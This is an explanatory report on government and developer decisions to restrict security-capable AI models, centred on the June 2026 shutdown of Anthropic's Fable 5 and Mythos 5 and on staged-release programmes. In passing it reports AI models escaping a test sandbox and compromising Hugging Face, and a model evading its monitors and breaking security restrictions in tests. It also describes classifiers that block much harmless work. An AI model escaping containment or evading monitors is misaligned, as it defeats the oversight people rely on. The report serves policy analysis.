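# Releasing and restricting security-sensitive AI during a national emergency

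## AI tools with security uses and what an emergency changes

Some general-purpose AI models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Companies use these models to repair their own systems, but criminals and spies can use them to break into other people's, so governments now treat access to the strongest models as a security matter. Developers and officials normally have weeks or months to decide who gets a new model, but in an emergency they may have hours. On 12 June 2026, a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to take two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Anthropic, the administration and outside critics disagree about the order.

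### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Developers offer models in two ways. A hosted, or closed, model runs on the provider's servers, and users send it requests without ever holding the weights. The provider can watch for misuse, close an account or switch the model off. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot switch it off if something goes wrong. The strongest models so far have been hosted, but their lead is short. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared the two kinds on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight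 Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Developers train the model to refuse, monitor how people use it, and add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

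Safeguards have improved but still miss some harmful requests. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore did not refuse about one request in twelve, though monitoring or a classifier might have caught some of those. For users it flags as potentially high-risk, OpenAI also trains the model to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve either attack or defence.

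### One ability, two uses

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of it. Defenders, the people and organisations who use security tools to protect systems, look for vulnerabilities in order to fix them. They often write exploits too, because an exploit proves that a flaw is real and helps them decide which of several hundred flaws to fix first. Attackers do the same work, then run the exploit against someone who has not installed the fix. Because attackers and defenders may type identical requests, no filter can reliably tell them apart by wording alone. Security people call an ability that serves both groups dual-use.

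Both uses were visible in 2026. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that large technology firms were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reported his worry that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on the same scale.

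Giving attackers and defenders the same AI tool helps attackers more, according to Horne's colleague Dave Chismon. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasoning. An attacker's program gets a clear signal because the exploit either works or fails, and failure has few consequences. Defenders act on live systems, often with no clear sign of success, and a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage they were trying to prevent. A human therefore has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it. This argument applies best to automatic changes on running networks. When defenders search their own source code for bugs, they get about as clear a signal as attackers do, so they can let the model work without a human weighing each step.

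### How fast the ability grew in 2026

One of the two ways AISI tracks cyber ability is through a set of self-contained exercises, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. From a model's success rates, the institute works out the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by nearly 6.

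In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both substantially exceeded the trend. It is hard to say by how much, because only six of the exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and the new models solved nearly all of those.

The other measure is the cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to attack from beginning to end. In The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours, the model starts with access to a small, weakly defended network and tries to take it over completely. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could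 not say whether the model would beat a well-defended system.

The institute then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a weak route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run.

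| Reported | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
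| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The conditions of the December test affect what its score means. AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the test measured what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The network had automatic security controls but no security team watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. AISI nonetheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models' real abilities probably go further.

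Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. For decisions about access, cost probably matters more than time. If an attack of this kind costs less than a cheap laptop, money and skill no longer keep many people from trying it, and much more depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards work.

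The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate test, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which the security-testing firm Irregular produced with OpenAI. It solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, up from 34, but left 140 unsolved.

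### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

Ten days after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), six senior officials predicted that, within months, frontier models would exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence.

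They addressed company boards and executives, and most of their advice was familiar:

- disconnect systems that have no need to be online
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer get updates
- tighten control over who can log in
- rehearse for a breach

They also urged defenders to use AI themselves, since attackers already did. They did not ask anyone to restrict a model.

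The officials gave no evidence for their timeline. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* noted that they cited no secret sources, and took them to mean that models with advanced hacking abilities would be publicly available within the year, but their text has no forecast about public availability. Later evidence supports their general warning. By late November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

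### Declared emergencies and urgent situations

An emergency can be declared or practical, and often it is only one of these. A declared emergency is a formal legal act that makes special powers available. A practical emergency is a situation in which waiting does harm, whatever its legal status. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have kept renewing it for decades, mostly when no urgent decision was pending. A universal jailbreak that starts circulating is urgent even if no president declares an emergency.

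Only some government powers depend on an emergency declaration. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a US president block dealings with foreign parties only after declaring a national emergency. Export controls, which require a government licence before a sensitive item goes to a foreign country or person, rest on a standing statute and need no declaration. The June order was an export control. Officials can therefore take very drastic measures without making the public finding that a declaration requires. A developer can also suspend its own hosted model without any legal power.

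Five public bodies do much of the testing, warning and restricting:

- The US Commerce Department runs most controls on dual-use exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, grants licences and enforces both.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests models for security risks. One example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a Chinese model whose developer planned to release the weights.
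- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian federal networks and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical services.
- AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, often tests models before their developers launch them.

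### Three ways to get the decision wrong

When officials or developers release a model too widely, the harm depends on the model's abilities, its safeguards, and whether the developer can still withdraw it. If a hosted model has a filter that misses harmful requests, the provider can work on the filter, but no one can recall the published weights of an equally able model once others have downloaded them.

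They can also withhold the model from people who need it. A water company with a small security team, or a volunteer who maintains software that thousands of firms rely on, may have no other way to find flaws before an attacker does. This error is harder to see than the misuse of a widely available model, which leaves an incident and a victim, and which investigators may trace to the tool. If a defender lacks the model, flaws go unfixed, and if someone later exploits one, hardly anyone will connect the breach with the decision about access. Officials who expect blame for visible incidents will probably lean towards restriction for that reason alone.

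Officials can also decide too late. While they deliberate, a dangerous model may stay online or a useful one may stay switched off. If open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by four to seven months, as AISI's figures suggest, a restriction that takes half a year to agree may cover an ability that anyone can already download.

Acting quickly to avoid the last of these errors makes the other two more likely, because people who decide quickly know less about what the model can do and who depends on it.

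### What an emergency changes

An emergency shortens the time for gathering evidence, which affects some kinds of evidence more than others. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy and four days in November to run GPT-6.2 Astra through it. Officials in an emergency might have four days but won't have five months, so they can only use tests that already exist. Old results are a weak substitute for new testing because a model can change without changing its name. Within weeks, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, under the same name, doubled the model's score on The Last Ones.

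Much of the evidence may also be secret, sometimes for good reasons. A public account of a working jailbreak or an unpatched flaw would let attackers use it, and an intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it learned of a plot. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from doing the usual check, which is to try the same prompts on other models to find out whether the danger is new.

Speed and secrecy reduce the number of people involved in the decision. The group may include only a few officials with security clearances, their lawyers, and executives at one company. The people most likely to be left out are those who know what a shutdown would break, such as a security team partway through using the model to repair its systems.

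Some of the choices also have effects that cannot be undone. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and users can strip out the safeguards, as AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out. Taking a hosted model offline can cause lasting harm too, even though the provider can switch it back on. In the meantime, someone could break into a hospital's network through a flaw that the model would have found, and restoring the model would not undo the damage.

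## The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public, and when its safety classifiers blocked a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5's safeguards as the strongest the company had applied to that point. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Mythos models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

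According to accounts from Anthropic's side, the US government knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had given notice several times and that officials had not objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports a stronger claim, from a person close to the company, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

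### Amazon's warning

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. In the week of the launch, its researchers found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and reported it to the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

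That version comes from two people familiar with Amazon. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that a Politico source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often ask it about security risks. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them or describe what they had found. If those calls took place, officials may have had information beyond Amazon's report.

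### The order of 12 June

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday before the order. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to Politico, as summarised by Digital Today, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to the phone after about 75 minutes, and three calls followed. A source at Anthropic said that in a call at 1 pm Eastern Time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Herrera and Nolan's source said that the government had never before told Anthropic it considered Fable 5 a national security threat.

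Both accounts could be true if the early calls were about a jailbreak and only the later one raised national security. Six days after the order, four members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Department (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked when the department had first contacted Anthropic, whether it had requested a voluntary pause, and whether the company had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem.

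At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick containing the order. Its main condition was that Anthropic needed a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (News Times, 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg story). A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered foreign customers, foreigners living in the US and some of Anthropic's employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

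Lutnick's order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but it took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said that the company's other models would stay online. Herrera and Nolan describe the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

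### How access returned

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Herrera and Nolan reported that talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, but contacts continued. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, an arrangement that people familiar with the talks said had reduced friction.

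On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees. Lutnick did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if officials cared most about who used the model, because they could vet a list of companies but not the general public.

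The remaining controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had added a classifier to block the technique Amazon had found and had made security commitments to the government. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls, according to DW.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
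| 12 June, about 10 pm | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on the government's list, once Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | A set of US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

### Why the administration acted

Officials and reporters have offered several explanations for the order, and more than one may be true. Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's statements, posts by a presidential adviser and a congressional hearing are on the record. Most other evidence about motive comes from anonymous sources on one side or the other of the dispute.

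In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, but he gave no supporting facts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule he cited covers a defined set of countries, whereas the order applied to foreigners from every country, including close allies.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order because the law did not require it. He referred to CAISI, the department's testing centre, for the technical assessment.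 Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That reported agreement leaves it unclear what the evaluation found on 12 June, though CAISI could still have thought the underlying model too dangerous to spread.

Officials gave the press a different emphasis, blaming Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on AI, posted on Saturday 13 June that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had then issued the order reluctantly. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness" the next day. A source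 familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

This explanation fits the timing well, since the letter followed within hours of the failed calls, but it fits the terms of the order less well. Lutnick based the restriction on nationality, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. He also included Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Officials may have wanted both models offline and used the legal tool they could apply fastest.

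A third explanation is that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti (2026) reported this in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing one unnamed person, but could not establish which group it was or how it had gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

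Two days later the Washington Post published a more specific story, also from anonymous officials. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then disclosed that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. If so, Amazon's warning prompted a decision officials were already considering. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests that the South Korean company was the mysterious group in Albergotti's story, which is plausible but unconfirmed. It also notes that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post. That is a reason to treat the Post's story with some care, since it makes Amazon's part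 in the shutdown look smaller.

Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that SK Telecom earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger Chinese interests. But the chipmaker SK hynix belongs to the same group and received Mythos access in the same expansion, so the parent's business does not easily explain why officials objected to SK Telecom in particular. SK Telecom denies any ties to China. Anthropic cut off the carrier's access when the White House asked, and Wired reported that officials did not threaten export controls at that point.

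According to Anthropic, the government overreacted to a minor finding. On 12 June the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the report it believed was behind the order showed a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. It said that every model it tested could do the same.

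The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic described what one jailbreak had produced, while officials seem to have been thinking about what later jailbreaks might get out of a model this capable. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not passed the level set by Mythos. By that reasoning, showing that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results would not answer the officials' concern. But officials have not published evidence that anyone had reached the more dangerous abilities through Fable 5, and Anthropic says nobody had.

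### The Pentagon dispute and the question of retaliation

Some critics saw a simpler motive, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of that dispute. In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

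On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of arrogance.

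Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin blocked these measures in March. In August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal and that Anthropic was still fighting a second designation, under a different law, in a Washington appeals court. That court had declined in April to suspend the second designation, and Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) described its judges as doubtful of Anthropic's case.

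Given this history, people understandably suspected retaliation in June. The order named one company, although Jassy had expressed concern about all of them. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) thinks an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor, though his argument does not depend on it.

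Sacks denied any connection and wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical capabilities. Several facts support him. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors. Relations had improved after April, when the company briefed officials on Mythos and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Anthropic was also not the only company to face pressure. At the administration's request, OpenAI initially limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners.

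The quick settlement does not rule out an intent to punish Anthropic. In March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government could punish the company publicly while still wanting to do business with it, and officials could have done the same in June. But her ruling covers only the measures of February and March. She had public posts in which the president and Hegseth attacked the company's views as they announced its punishment, and nothing so direct has emerged about the June order. The dispute probably made officials less willing to take Amodei's word about the jailbreak, but it is unknown whether it also made them want to hurt the company.

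### Effects on customers and defenders

Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably how many people could have used Fable 5, since it had been available for only three days. The company did not say how many had tried it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using it, but he did not say how many.

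One customer, the US legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion had used the model for three days at most, and Anthropic's older models still worked, so it would have to show why they were not an adequate substitute. As a US company, it lost access only because Anthropic could not separate US users from foreign ones.

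Losing Mythos 5 probably mattered more to people defending computer systems than losing Fable 5, because Fable 5 already refused much of the work they wanted to do. Wingrove and Metz reported that about 200 firms had Mythos access through Glasswing in early June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to only some of them before the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of US allies, but gave no figure.

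Many security professionals thought the restrictions did more harm than good. More than 80 signed an open letter on 14 June asking Lutnick to lift them, and Tom's Hardware later put the number at about 100. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", so the restrictions had taken a tool from defenders while attackers could still use others.

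The order also came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Many of its foreign-born employees needed the models for their work.

Customers who got Fable 5 back in July found it somewhat less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* predicted that defensive security work would also become harder. Some professionals had already complained that the original safeguards hindered their work.

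## Releasing a powerful model in stages

Before anyone outside the company uses a new model, its developer has four broad options. It can withhold the model, give it to a vetted group, release it to the public with strong safeguards, or release it fully, with no special limits on security work. The fullest release is to publish the weights.

Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but its developer still has to test it, and it can do damage during testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Withholding a model also prevents defenders from using it.

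A developer that releases a model publicly with strong safeguards has to decide how much legitimate work to block. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safety classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger than at any earlier launch. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers should therefore not give access to anything very dangerous, but programmers and security teams get more refusals in their ordinary work.

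Developers can combine these options, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, a single model that refuses fewer security requests from approved customers.

### How the "Critical" rating shaped Astra's release

OpenAI bases such decisions on its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules that it first published in December 2023. The framework has ratings for dangerous abilities, and the two that matter here are High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and a model needs to meet only one:

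- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. Without waiting to confirm the rating, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and tests.

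By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but the company worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training. So its staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser. Its attack started when the browser opened a single file, broke out of the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer.

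OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating, and released it two days later. The rating allowed a release as long as OpenAI had stronger safeguards during development and before release, and OpenAI judged that it did. The company had made the same kind of judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High and had less strict requirements. So the rating sets the conditions for a release, and the decision depends on whether the company thinks it has met them. OpenAI first judged that it had not yet met them for Astra, and changed that judgement 27 days later.

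One obvious weakness is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards and stood to earn money from the launch. Still, its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed some unwelcome findings, including that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI relied on this kind of monitoring as a second line of defence against unauthorised actions by the model. It pointed out that Astra broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests, but this is reassuring only if the monitors and tests catch most of the bad behaviour.

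### A staged release, step by step

OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders is called Daybreak. It grew out of a scheme named Trusted Access for Cyber, which the company started in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Daybreak itself launched in May. On 10 August, three days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI added two levels of access called Blue and Red, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported. By late November, OpenAI described the levels like this:

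| Level | Who can get it | Main uses | Astra's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Code review, patching, planning defences | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, sorting vulnerabilities, responding to break-ins | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Writing exploits, authorised test attacks | Fewer refusals |

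The developer first has to choose its partners. An organisation that wants to join OpenAI's Daybreak fills in a form and then proves that it is a real business through Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI then makes its own checks and decides whether to approve the applicant for Blue, Red or both, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The company considers the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee a place. Governments also sometimes influence the choice, as US officials did with the limited preview of GPT-5.6.

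A thief can take over a genuine defender's account after the initial identity check, so OpenAI makes individual members register a physical security key and turns off sign-in by password or text message. It gave existing members until 1 October to comply or lose access. Organisations with Red access must make their staff sign in through a central company system. These organisations need another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI launched in November, and by default they can connect to it only from internet addresses they have registered.

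Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into a product for customers. The extra permissions are off until an administrator turns them on for particular people or projects, so a company can let its security team write exploits without giving its sales staff the same ability. The model still refuses some requests, even from Red members.

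The developer needs logs to check whether partners follow the rules. But attackers would like to steal a log of unfixed flaws, so some customers want OpenAI to keep no record of their requests, an arrangement called Zero Data Retention. Joining Daybreak does not include it. OpenAI says customers who already have it generally need an additional arrangement, Private Safety Processing, before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. This compromise is sensible in principle, because a developer that could not see the most sensitive work would have to rely on its partners' good behaviour.

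Developers can widen access to some abilities faster than others. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that Astra went to Daybreak's enterprise customers on 3 September and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users, outside software developers and cloud platforms over the following days. Astra's advanced security features spread much more slowly. OpenAI had promised them first to a small group of testers and then to Blue members, but Blue members were still waiting in late November.

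Removing a partner from a hosted model, as Anthropic did with SK Telecom, is technically easy. OpenAI's access settings take about 10 to 15 minutes to change. But the partner keeps what it has already learned, including any flaws the model has found and any exploits it has written. If a developer removes someone for misuse, it may also have to warn the owners of the systems that person was studying.

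### Project Glasswing and Daybreak compared

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, many of which make widely used software. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported "2,000 approved organizations and workspaces" for Daybreak, a figure that may include several workspaces at one company.

| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
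| Size | About 200 organisations in June 2026 | About 2,000 organisations and workspaces in September 2026 |
| Admission | By invitation from Anthropic, with US officials later approving lists of partners | By application to OpenAI, with separate approval for Blue and Red |
| Who pays | Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits at launch; partners pay after that | Customers pay, with $1 billion in subsidies for defenders short of money |
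| Permitted work | Finding and fixing flaws in partners' own and open-source software | A wider range of defensive work, plus authorised test attacks for Red members |

Glasswing can protect many people through a small number of well-chosen partners, because if Apple or Microsoft uses it to fix a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits. But a water company also has its own settings, old equipment and in-house programs, which no large software maker will check for it. Daybreak can reach more organisations of that kind, provided they have staff who can use it.

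OpenAI's $1 billion covers training and technical support as well as access, and the company wants defenders to use the subsidised access within six months. The actual cost to OpenAI may be well below that if it counts access at the prices it charges customers. Applying does not guarantee help, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

### The case for giving defenders a head start

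Policy researchers call this differential access. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, described three approaches for AI cyber abilities, which become stricter as the risk grows: promote access, manage access, and deny by default. They argued that even under the strictest approach, some defenders should get the ability so that they can prepare before attackers have something similar. Astra's release roughly follows this plan, with code review open to ordinary customers and exploit writing limited to Red members.

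The argument for releasing a model in stages is that it gives defenders a head start. Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in a web server. If the server's maker has the model first, it can prepare a fix and get customers to install it before attackers find the flaw. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the maker has to write, test and distribute a fix while attackers need only one working exploit. The head start helps even if attackers catch up later, because fewer flaws will be left for them to use.

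It is hard to say how long the lead will last. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that most estimates range from China already having comparable models to China getting them in slightly less than a year. AISI found that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, which suggests a similar or shorter lead over everyone else. Delays in admitting defenders use up that time. By late November, Blue members had waited about twelve weeks for Astra's extra abilities, nearly half of a six-month lead, though they could use other OpenAI models with fewer refusals in the meantime.

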